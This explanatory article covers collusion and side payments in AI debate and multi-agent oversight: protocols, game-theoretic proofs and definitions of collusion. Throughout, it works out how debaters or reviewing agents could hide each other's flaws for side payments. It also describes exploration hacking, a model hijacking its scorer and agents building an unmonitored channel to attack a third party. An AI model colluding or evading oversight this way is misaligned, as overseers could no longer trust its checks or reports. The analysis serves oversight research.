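# Collusion and side payments in AI debate and multi-agent oversight

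## How AI debate works and what counts as collusion

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems in which two systems argue about a question and a judge, usually a human or a weaker model, decides which one won. It is a form of scalable oversight, a family of methods that use AI systems to help people check work they could not check alone. Many of these methods depend on one system having a reason to point out another's mistakes. They fail if the systems do better by colluding, which means keeping quiet about each other's mistakes. One system may give another something of value in return for its silence, which is called a side payment.

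Developers need such methods because they train AI systems by rewarding good work, so somebody has to be able to tell good work from bad. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent carrying out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many choices, and its instructions will not mention everything it should avoid, such as computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then writing up the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to spot that in the finished paper. Mistakes in supervision can also affect how a system behaves on other tasks. Li and colleagues point to systems that learned to edit software tests so that their code always passed, some of which then behaved dishonestly in settings unrelated to coding.

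In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by how much help the supervisor needs. A person can demonstrate some tasks. A person can't perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can judge them on sight. In harder tasks, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so a second system has to point it out. That criticism may also be flawed, and so may the reply to it. In a debate, the systems continue this exchange until they reach something a person can judge.

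### The protocol

In its simplest form a debate has five steps.

1. Two agents, Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
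5. Each agent's reward is its own win, so training pushes each to maximise its probability of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one agent resigns because it expects nothing more it could say to change the judge's mind. The debate follows one line through the tree of possible arguments instead of covering all the merits of Alaska and Bali. An agent that abandons its line loses, as Alice would if she switched to Hawaii. One line can be enough because a strong opponent steers the debate towards the weakest point.

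Debate is used to train the agents. After training, the overseer can take the answers from step 2 and skip the argument, since an agent that has learned to expect a challenge should give an answer that survives one. The scheme rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. They ran a small test in which two debaters took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that could not see the rest. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels and the liar had to name its false digit in advance. One debater always argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, so they could not agree on the same lie.

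### Why debate might reach beyond the judge

The theoretical case for debate comes from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. The argument models the human judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Without help, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one powerful agent gives it a solution to check, it can also answer the questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify once found, such as sudoku puzzles.

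Debate adds a second agent that attacks what the first has said, and the number of turns can grow with the length of the question. If both agents play perfectly, the same judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Theorists generally believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

For example, suppose the question is how many primes lie below 2^100, a 31-digit number. No judge could test every candidate. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits it in the same way. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge has only had to do some subtraction and test whether that number is prime. If Alice's total was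 right, Bob has no false count to name and cannot win.

The outcome in this example depends on Bob. The judge never checks the ranges that Bob doesn't challenge, and accepts them because Bob, who is assumed to want to win, did not object. If Bob instead wants Alice's lie to stand, he can challenge a half that she counted correctly and lose on purpose. The judge then accepts a false total even though it followed every step correctly.

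Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as only analogies, and later theory has tried to bring them closer to practice. Their theorem allows the debaters unlimited computing power. Beth Barnes pointed out in 2020 that a debater with realistic limits can produce an obfuscated argument, a false argument that an equally able opponent cannot efficiently refute. Newer protocols avoid this for restricted classes of problems. In Li and colleagues' protocol, one debater, Alice, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and the other, Bob, either shows that the claim is too sensitive to small errors in them or picks one for further debate. Honest play is then a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the opponent does. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) reduces the judge's work, so that the number of transcript bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's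 size.

Real judges are less reliable than these idealised ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that, in one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the fall may be due to chance. Even with a perfect judge, the best strategy for winning may not be the best for an agent that could gain from losing.

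### Zero-sum games and the prisoner's dilemma

In game theory, a game specifies the players, the moves available to each, and a payoff for each player in every outcome. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player values that outcome. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of moves from which no player could gain by changing only its own move.

In a simplified debate, each agent's answer contains one flaw, and each agent decides whether to expose the other's flaw without seeing the other's choice. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. If both make the same choice, the judge tosses a coin, so each gets 0.5 on average. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

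| | Bob exposes | Bob stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice exposes** | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| **Alice stays silent** | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The payoffs add up to the same constant, 1, in every cell. This makes the game zero-sum, since one player can gain only what the other loses. Alice and Bob each do better by exposing the other's flaw, whatever the other does, so mutual exposure is the only Nash equilibrium. Mutual silence would give each of them 0.5, the same as mutual exposure, so they have nothing to gain by agreeing to it.

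Both agents might also have an outside stake, which is something they gain or lose apart from the protocol's reward. For example, each might gain a further 0.25 if neither flaw is revealed, perhaps because both flaws serve an aim the agents share.

| | Bob exposes | Bob stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice exposes** | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| **Alice stays silent** | 0, 1 | 0.75, 0.75 |

This game is non-zero-sum, because some outcomes are better for both agents than others. It is also a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if neither does, both get token sentences. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does,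 but both prefer the outcome where neither confesses to the one where both do.

A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting (here, confessing) alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating alone. In the second table these are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players would do better under mutual cooperation.

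The overseer of a debate is in the prosecutor's position and wants the agents to defect. The dilemma helps the overseer only if the outside stake is small enough. If the stake were larger than 0.5 for each agent, each would gain more from mutual silence than from a win, so neither would be tempted to break the silence and it would become an equilibrium. Repetition can have a similar effect, because players who expect to meet again can reward silence and punish exposure. John Nash noted in the early 1950s that cooperation can be an equilibrium in a repeated game with no fixed end. Repetition makes no such difference in a zero-sum game, which is why Irving and colleagues expected optimal play to stay the same even if debaters remember earlier debates.

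### What counts as collusion

The textbook case of collusion is a cartel, in which firms act together to keep prices high at their customers' expense. Economic usage stays close to this case. For example, *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) applies the word to agents that keep their payoffs above the Nash level while a third party's payoff falls below its own Nash level. Researchers who apply the word to AI systems disagree about which feature of the cartel matters.

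Some researchers define collusion by the harm it does. Foxabbott and colleagues proposed such a definition in 2023, and Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues describe and criticise it in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026). The definition starts from the common notion of a secret, intentional agreement that benefits the parties at others' expense, but drops the secrecy and intention because the damage is the same without them. Agents therefore collude if at least two of them do better than in some baseline and every victim does worse. Rose and colleagues object that this comparison requires a known utility function for each agent, and language models may not have coherent ones. They ask instead whether the agents communicated and then took actions that the system's operator regards as harmful.

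*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) includes secrecy in its definition of collusion. This is useful in practice because, as long as people can stop an AI system they catch misbehaving, the most dangerous plans are the ones it would have to hide. But the definition is a poor fit for a recent incident that many people call collusion. Rose and colleagues recount that during a test by OpenAI in 2026, agents used a flaw in a package manager to build an unmonitored channel between themselves, and that they coordinated attacks on a third party, the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found little sign that the agents were trying to escape human notice.

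In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) define "AI collusion" most broadly, as any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They argue that simple systems may have no intentions, and that explicit agreement may be hard to distinguish from tacit understanding when systems communicate in ways unlike human speech. Agents may also cooperate against their overseer's wishes because they share a goal. The definition is hard to apply because whether cooperation is unwanted depends on whose wishes count. For example, when a monitoring system reports a misbehaving agent to a human, the monitor and the human cooperate in a way that harms the agent. If harm were the only test, this would be collusion, and it looks innocent only because the overseer wanted the report.

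Debaters can also reach a bad joint outcome without any agreement. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models debaters who answer a question one after another, choosing between two possible answers. They care mainly about the judge choosing them, but very slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. The truth is a little easier to support than the lie. With two debaters, both tell the truth, because if the first lied, the second could win by contradicting it. With three, all of them lie. If the first two disagreed, the third would decide the majority, and it would choose the lie because it slightly prefers the judge to be wrong. The first two foresee this, so they lie too. This counts as collusion if the term is defined by harm, but not if it requires a secret agreement.

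*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the most workable definition for oversight, under which agents collude when they coordinate on an outcome that serves their own preferences but runs against the purpose of the protocol. This definition specifies whose wishes count, doesn't require secrecy, and excludes ordinary teamwork. But it doesn't help an overseer recognise collusion, because two debaters who agree because both are right look the same as two who have agreed on a lie.

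### Side payments between AI systems

A side payment is anything of value that one agent gives another, outside the protocol's rewards, to change its behaviour. The side contract is the agreement behind it, which sets what each party will report and pay. Colluders who gain equally may need no payment. In the model from *Data-Driven Contract Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Collusion Detection* (2021), colluding agents of the same type split the effort without payment. When their types differ, the agent with the higher type does all the work and pays the other. In the second table above, the agents gain equally because each hides one flaw for the other. If only Alice's answer had a flaw, Bob would give up a win by hiding it, so Alice would have to compensate him.

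The payment need not be money. Bob might let a flaw pass today in return for the same favour in a later debate, or two reviewers might approve each other's work. Agents could also share computing time, access or information. Duclaux and colleagues note that in the OpenAI incident, some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, which looks irrational for each agent individually. Help with a common goal is the hardest kind of payment to distinguish from plain agreement, because an agent that cares about some result in the world may accept losing a debate to get it.

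A debater may be able to pursue another aim without losing the debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater that chooses among several winning arguments to convey extra information to the judge. They show that the amount of extra information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while the verdict stays correct. A debater could presumably send its opponent an offer in the same way, since the opponent reads the same transcript.

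Near-identical agents might collude without either making an offer. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument from decision theory that an agent should cooperate with a close copy of itself, even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because the copy will probably make the same choice. Debate often uses two copies of one model, since that is the simplest way to match the debaters in strength.

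### Three places where collusion can arise

When Irving and colleagues discussed collusion in 2018, they meant collusion between the two debaters. They rejected the idea of making debate less competitive by rewarding both agents when both seemed honest, because the agents "could collude and make statements that sound consistent but are both lies". They also imagined an agent that hacks the debate software so that both sides win forever. The other agent could win the debate by reporting the attempt, but it would have to prefer that single win to winning forever.

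A debater may also collude with the judge. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggest training models to predict human verdicts and letting these models decide most debates. Giving the debaters opposed rewards does not give such a judge a reason to rule correctly. Colluding with a judge differs from attacking one, though the verdict may be equally wrong. Hammond and colleagues trained a small language model on documents that mentioned tricks for manipulating other models, then had it write film reviews for a high score. It tried to hijack the scorer in 4% of cases when the scorer was supposedly another model, and never when the scorer was supposedly human. The two models did not collude, because the scoring model was the target of the attack and gained nothing from it.

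A third setting is agents that review each other's work. For example, one agent writes software and another checks it, and they may later swap roles. The rules need not give them opposing interests, and both may benefit from approving each other's work too easily. Some oversight schemes are cooperative by design. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), models work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify, and the judge's accuracy rose by 12.9% on average. This scheme gives up the opposing interests that debate relies on, so it would need another source of protection against collusion.

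### Where opinions divide

Researchers hold four broad views of how serious the problem of collusion is. One, which the AI researcher Vojtěch Kovařík has defended, is that strictly opposed rewards keep debaters honest because they leave nothing to bargain over. Sceptics expect capable agents to reach a deal anyway, because they probably care about more than the debate's reward. A more practical view is that system design and training might stop agents from making or keeping a deal. The fourth, from contract theory, is that designers should let agents bargain but set the rewards so that no deal is worth making.

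Much of the disagreement stems from three questions. The first is whether the agents share the same beliefs, since agents that disagree about the odds might value the same deal differently. The second is whether the overseer can check the evidence an agent presents. The third is whether AI agents act on the rewards they are given.

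## The view that strictly opposed rewards keep debaters honest

On this view, the original design of debate already removes the motive for collusion. One debater can gain only what the other loses, so a debater that hides a flaw in its opponent's argument gives up reward, and the two have no joint gain that could make up for that loss. The mathematics is correct, but it rules out collusion in a real debate only if the debaters care about nothing except the reward the debate gives them, which is a strong assumption.

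### Why no agreement can benefit both debaters

Suppose the payoffs of two debaters, Alice and Bob, add up to a constant c in every outcome. Without an agreement, Alice expects u and Bob expects c − u.

1. An agreement that benefits both must give Alice more than u and Bob more than c − u, so together they must expect more than c.
2. Every outcome pays them exactly c in total, so every average over outcomes does too, and no such agreement exists.

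A side payment in the same reward can't make both debaters better off, because Bob receives whatever Alice gives up and the total is still c. Trading wins across ten debates that each give the winner 1 doesn't help either, because the debaters' rewards add up to 10 however they divide the wins. But Step 2 assumes that both debaters assign the same probabilities to the outcomes. Debaters with different beliefs might both expect to gain from the same deal.

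When rewards are strictly opposed, if hiding a flaw raises Alice's expected payoff, it lowers Bob's by the same amount, so Bob wants the judge to see the flaw. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies this incentive in a simplified model called feature debate. The model describes the world as a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The question asks for a quantity that depends on the features, and each debater states an answer. The debaters then take turns revealing one feature at a time. After N turns each, the judge forms a best estimate of the quantity. A debater's payoff is the distance from its opponent's answer to this estimate, minus the distance from its own answer.

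Suppose Alice answers 0.7 and Bob answers 0.4. If the judge's estimate ends at 0.6, Alice is off by 0.1 and Bob by 0.2, so Alice gets 0.1 and Bob gets −0.1. If Bob knows of a feature that would bring the estimate down to 0.5, revealing it reverses the payoffs. Any change in the estimate that helps one debater hurts the other.

Kovařík and Carey also prove that optimal play leads to the truth if the answer depends on at most N features. Either debater can reveal all of them alone, so a feature stays hidden only if both debaters leave it out. The guarantee no longer holds if the debate is too short for one debater to reveal every feature, even though the payoffs are still opposed. Opposed payoffs therefore remove a reason to collude, but they don't ensure that the judge learns the truth.

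It is a standard result that a player in a two-player zero-sum game gets the same expected payoff in every Nash equilibrium. Debaters with opposed payoffs therefore have no better equilibrium to move to, whereas players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may be able to move from a bad equilibrium to one that is better for both.

Strictly opposed rewards cover only the debaters, however, so both can harm the judge without colluding. Michael Cohen (2020), in *The “AI Debate” Debate*, worried that each debater has an incentive to trick the human operator into running code that takes over the world and settles the debate in that debater's favour. He compared the debaters to two people shooting at the same basket from opposite sides, each trying to score first. Their balls may collide, but if both keep shooting, somebody will probably score. Cohen's remedy was to put the human in a sealed room and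 end the debate as soon as the human leaves. Nothing the human did after leaving could then change the result, so the debaters would have no reason to try to influence those actions.

### How well-meant changes can undo the protection

In 2020 Kovařík argued that designers could easily remove the opposition between debaters by accident. He presented debate as a fix for a simpler scheme, in which a person asks one powerful AI system a question and rewards it if they like the answer. With a second system, the person can compare two answers, which is easier than scoring one, or can reward one system (the critic) for finding flaws in the answer of the other (the proposer). The critic gets 1 and the proposer gets 0 if the critic exposes a flaw, and the rewards are reversed if it finds none.

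Kovařík expected debate to break if both debaters were penalised for an inconclusive result, or both rewarded for good proposals, because they would then have a combined reward to protect. Either change might be sensible in a discussion between people, which is why strictly opposed rewards can look needlessly hostile. But suppose both debaters get 1 whenever the judge approves of both answers. Bob then gets 1 whether he exposes the flaw in Alice's answer or hides it, so the smallest favour from Alice could persuade him to hide it.

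In Kovařík's own example, which concerns penalties, a debater notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in its opponent's proposal. Naming the flaw would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Suppose the debater wins 50% of the time if it says nothing, and 55% of the time if it names the flaw and the judge follows. Its expected payoff from naming the flaw then depends on how the rules treat a confused judge.

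| If the judge is confused | Debater stays silent | Debater names the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The debate is a draw, worth 0.5 to each | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545 |
| Both debaters lose | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 |

The debater should name the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but silence is slightly better if confusion makes both debaters lose. This assumes a way of combining the percentages that Kovařík didn't specify. If naming the flaw raised the overall chance of winning to 55% after accounting for the risk of confusion, speaking would be better under either rule.

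The problem doesn't depend on these figures. Let q be the chance of confusion and d the rise in the chance of winning if the judge follows. If confusion leads to a draw, speaking is worth 0.5 + (1 − q)d, which beats the 0.5 from silence for any positive d. If confusion makes both debaters lose, speaking is worth (1 − q)(0.5 + d), which beats silence only if d is larger than 0.5q/(1 − q). For q = 0.1, this threshold is about 5.6 percentage points, just above the 5 in the example. The penalty therefore discourages debaters from naming the flaws that are hardest to explain, which the judge is unlikely to find alone.

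The debaters don't need to agree on this or trust each other. Silence also benefits the opponent, whose expected payoff would otherwise fall from 0.5 to 0.405, but each debater can make the calculation alone. Kovařík suggested testing any proposed change by imagining the debaters as greedy and extremely clever people. Some changes pass this test. For example, he expected debate to be safer with cross-examination, which makes a debater's inconsistencies easier to expose.

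Kovařík assumed that the debaters care only about winning by argument, and he treated making this true as a separate problem that any advanced AI system would pose. One reader objected that training could produce debaters whose goals only seem to be opposed. Suppose the judge presses a button when Alice wins. Alice might learn to want the button pressed, while Bob learns to want no current in the wire behind it. In training, one of them gets what it wants exactly when the other doesn't. But both would get what they want if they persuaded the judge to cut the wire and then press the button.

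### What a side payment changes

Debaters may also have an outside stake in the result. Even if this stake is too small to make a debater stay silent without a side payment, it may be large enough to make a deal possible. The following illustrative model shows why. Neither the model nor its numbers come from any study.

A proposer has given a flawed answer, and a critic has noticed the flaw. If the critic exposes it, a reward of g moves from the proposer to the critic. If the critic stays silent, the proposer gains an outside stake a and the critic an outside stake b. The proposer can also offer the critic a payment p to stay silent.

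| | Proposer gets | Critic gets |
|---|---|---|
| Critic exposes the flaw | −g | g |
| Critic stays silent without payment | a | b |
| Critic stays silent for a payment of p | a − p | b + p |

Without a payment, the critic stays silent only if b is larger than g, so the overseer can prevent silence by making the reward g large. With a payment p, the critic stays silent if b + p is larger than g, so it needs a payment above g − b. The proposer prefers paying to being exposed if a − p is larger than −g, so it will pay anything below g + a. A payment that suits both exists whenever g − b is smaller than g + a, which simplifies to a + b > 0.

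Suppose g = 1, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. Without a payment, the critic would give up 1 to gain 0.1 by staying silent, so it exposes the flaw. But if the proposer pays the critic between 0.9 and 1.2 to stay silent, both do better than if the critic exposes the flaw. At a price of 1.05, the critic ends up with 1.15 instead of 1, and the proposer with −0.85 instead of −1.

The reward g doesn't appear in the condition for a deal. If the overseer makes it ten times larger, the price rises to between 9.9 and 10.2, but the range stays the same width. Both limits rise because the critic gives up more and the proposer has more to lose. A larger reward helps the overseer only if the proposer can't afford the larger payment. If both stakes are zero, the range shrinks to the single price g, at which neither debater gains, as the proof for constant-sum games requires. The overseer is safer with a critic that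 dislikes the flaw's consequences. With the original reward and b at −0.3, the critic would want more than 1.3, but the proposer would still pay no more than 1.2.

The proposer may not need resources beyond the debates themselves, because it could promise to hide an equally serious flaw in one of the critic's later answers. By keeping this promise, the proposer would lose g and the critic would gain g, and a transfer of g lies inside the range whenever both stakes are positive. Such a trade is pointless in constant-sum debates, but even small outside stakes make it worthwhile.

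The model assumes that payments lose no value in transfer and that the debaters can enforce their agreement. If some value is lost, the range narrows and may disappear. The model also starts after the proposer has given a flawed answer. A debater that plans a deal in advance would compare the deal with giving an honest answer, and may then need a stronger form of commitment.

In Sornwanee's model, debaters slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. Suppose a debater gets 1 if the judge selects it and loses 0.1 if the judge ends up with the right answer. If both debaters tell the truth, each has an even chance of selection and expects 0.4, compared with 0.5 if both lie. They still tell the truth in equilibrium, because a debater that contradicts a lie gets 0.9.

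Sornwanee doesn't discuss agreements between debaters, but these payoffs imply that both would gain from a binding agreement to lie, even without a side payment. Without such an agreement, the first debater would have to lie and then pay the second at least 0.4 to cooperate. That would leave the first debater with at most 0.1, so it would rather tell the truth. In this example, competition protects the judge only if the debaters can't make a binding agreement before they answer.

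### What recent protocols guarantee

Theorists have kept the debaters' payoffs opposed in newer protocols. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) sets one player's payoff to the probability that the judge's procedure accepts the claim and the other's to 1 minus that probability, so the two always add up to 1.

Such protocols also come with a proof about how the debaters will behave in equilibrium. Most equilibrium concepts consider only unilateral deviations, in which one player changes its strategy alone. Collusion is a joint deviation, in which both players change their strategies together, so a proof about unilateral deviations doesn't rule it out unless something else about the game does.

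*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. In one example, Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. She divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains one. A quick test shows Bob that the number isn't prime, but to say which of Alice's claims is false he would have to find a factor, and there is no known efficient way to do that. In earlier protocols Bob had to pick an interval to challenge, and he would probably pick the wrong one.

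Prover-estimator debate asks Bob only for probabilities.

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks her claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, and the protocol compares his earlier probability with what these new ones imply.
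4. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate continues on that subclaim in the same way.
5. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities in the comparison.

Alice earns a reward proportional to the error in Bob's probability if she correctly says whether it is too high or too low, and Bob loses the same amount. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob is off by only 0.1, so she earns little from her obfuscated argument.

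The proof requires that Alice can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. The number ρ measures this sensitivity. In July 2026 a revision of the paper corrected the definition of stability, after three of its authors found an error in the main theorem. If the debate has d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice with a stable argument has an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. If she always lies, Bob has a strategy that keeps her expected reward close to zero and takes only moderately more computation than hers.

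Brown-Cohen and colleagues use Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader (Alice) commits to a strategy and a follower (Bob) then chooses his best response. In equilibrium, Bob can't do better by responding differently to Alice's strategy, and Alice can't do better by choosing another strategy, given how Bob would respond. This definition doesn't rule out that both could do better by changing their strategies together. Because the payoffs are exactly opposed, debaters that want only this reward can't both gain from a joint change, but the theorem doesn't cover debaters with outside stakes.

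Even a small outside stake in the answer could matter, because the guaranteed reward for honesty is small. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/256, or about 0.004, while the reward in the last round alone can be as high as 1. She could instead lie and then accept all of Bob's probabilities as about right, which would lose her nothing further. If she had an outside stake of 0.01 in the false answer, she would prefer to lie when Bob plays honestly, and she wouldn't need to pay him anything. The overseer could fix this by scaling up all the rewards, but that wouldn't prevent a side payment.

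In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol with a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one if he picks a paper at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, one wrongly counted paper would overturn it, and Bob might have only a one in 50 chance of finding it. In that case he can object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

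The judge checks only the sub-claim at the end of the chain. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single debate has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a false claim, and about 300 debates have a 99% chance. With 99 sub-claims at each level, checking everything would take nearly a million judgements.

In this protocol one debater wins and the other loses, and honest play is a dominant strategy for both. A dominant strategy is easier to train for than a Stackelberg equilibrium, but it also concerns only unilateral deviations. Defection is dominant in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, yet both players would do better if they cooperated. Again, it is the opposed payoffs that prevent the debaters from gaining jointly, and the proof doesn't account for outside stakes or side payments.

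If Alice did pay Bob, he could easily defeat the protocol by always picking a paper that really does support her claim, and repeating the debate wouldn't help. However, an honest Bob only has to understand the structure of the argument well enough to choose among its sub-claims with the right probabilities. He doesn't need to know which ones are false. If the structure is explicit enough for ordinary software to process, the overseer could presumably make the random choice itself, and Alice would have nobody to pay. This would be harder with informal arguments, where working out how much a conclusion depends on each piece of evidence takes judgement.

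*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent honest. It also defines equilibrium as a state in which neither debater can raise its expected payoff by changing its policy on its own. In the proposed plan, one trained model plays both debaters. If that model cared equally about the rewards of both copies, a constant-sum debate would give it no reason to prefer exposing a flaw to hiding it, and any small outside incentive could determine which it did.

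Training should still push each copy to win, since it rewards the two roles separately. But it can reinforce only the arguments the model tries. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, debaters might never use good counterarguments they don't want humans to know about. An overseer might not be able to tell this from an agreement to stay silent. Buhl and colleagues suggest keeping Alice's policy fixed and training Bob further to see whether her reward falls. They had no reliable way to rule out exploration hacking, and in 2025 they didn't think debate could yet support a strong argument for an AI system's safety.

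### Giving up opposed roles

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, from July 2026, proposes dropping the adversarial roles. It argues that debate encourages models to be persuasive, which can conflict with being honest. In Disagreement Resolution, two models, called consultants, answer a question independently. If their answers differ, they look for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends. Each consultant can then keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree, or after five turns, and a weaker model judges the result. In the debates used for comparison, both consultants had to defend their original answers for all five turns.

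The experiment used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two consultants was right. The consultants were either GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 or GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The two pairs, three sets of questions and two small judge models made 12 conditions.

| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments from both consultants | 57.0% |
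| Disagreement Resolution | 62.1% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 conditions, and in eight of these the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. Its average advantage was 4.3 percentage points with GPT-4o and Claude, but 21.3 with GLM and Kimi.

The debates did very badly, since picking one of the two answers at random would have been right half the time. The stronger consultant in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on average, so a judge that always trusted it would have done slightly better than Disagreement Resolution. A further test used questions on which each consultant was right about half the time, so that always trusting the stronger one would not help. On these questions, Disagreement Resolution averaged about 59% across the conditions and beat debate in 11 of 12, so the discussions did help the judge find the right answer.

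But this experiment can't show whether oversight needs opposed rewards, because it didn't train any model on rewards. It used existing models, on the assumption that they would broadly follow instructions and reason reliably. Kovařík's argument is about systems that pursue their own reward and will hide a flaw if doing so increases that reward. The consultants had instructions to look for the truth and no evident reason to do anything else.

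The results also show how much Disagreement Resolution depends on the consultants' honesty. When the consultants agreed, GPT-4o-mini as judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. They agreed at least 96% of the time, so most of the wrong verdicts must have come from cases where both settled on the wrong answer. The judge would probably also have accepted a false answer from two consultants that colluded. If a developer trained consultants by rewarding both whenever the judge accepted their shared answer, the consultants would gain by agreeing on any answer, whether or not it was true.

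Debate may also do better with more capable judges. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, Disagreement Resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate won by 3.7 and 2.8 points with stronger ones. All of these judges were AI models, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that weak models are a poor guide to how people respond to debate. An overseer with capable judges may therefore gain little accuracy by giving up opposed rewards, and would lose their protection against collusion.

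## The view that capable agents will reach a deal anyway

Debaters with opposed rewards still have something to bargain over if they want anything besides those rewards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), doubts that developers could train debaters that want only their rewards. He expects capable agents to have some outcome that they all prefer to honest competition, and to find a way to hold one another to it. The claim about motive is hard to reject, although it leaves open how much the agents would gain. Proofs support the claim about enforcement for small computer programs, but there is nothing comparable for trained AI models.

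### Why exact opposites are hard to make

Yudkowsky set out his argument in 2022, in an exchange with the researcher Eric Drexler, who had proposed getting trustworthy answers from groups of AI systems that might each be untrustworthy. Suppose an overseer sets 20 superintelligent systems to check one another, and all of them would gain more by cooperating than by exposing one another. Yudkowsky saw "a certain hubris" in believing that the overseer could prevent it. The overseer may have blocked every way of coordinating that people have thought of, but more capable systems may think of others.

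The systems wouldn't need similar goals to reach a deal. Two of them might want the world's resources for different purposes and still both gain by sharing them instead of fighting. Yudkowsky allowed an exception for two systems with exactly opposite goals, since at least one of them might have a reason to betray the other. But he thought making such a pair would take far more control over an AI's goals than current methods provide. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its behaviour scores well, without anyone specifying the resulting goals directly.

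Another participant objected that goals are easy to invert. Putting a minus sign in front of a formula that counts paperclips turns a system that maximises paperclips into one that minimises them. This works for goals written as formulas, including the reward in a debate, and debate protocols already give one debater the exact negative of the other's reward. But developers can't invert whatever goals a debater has acquired after training on that reward in the same way.

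Two agents rank some pair of gambles the same way unless their preferences are exactly opposite or one of them is indifferent to everything. Even a slight departure from exact opposition can therefore give them a shared preference. For example, suppose Alice values three possible outcomes at 1, 0 and 0.5, and Bob values them at 0, 1 and 0.5. Their values for each outcome add up to 1, so no change can benefit both. If Bob instead values the third outcome at 0.51, both agents prefer it to a gamble with a 49.5% chance of the first outcome and a 50.5% chance of the second, which is worth 0.495 to Alice and 0.505 to Bob.

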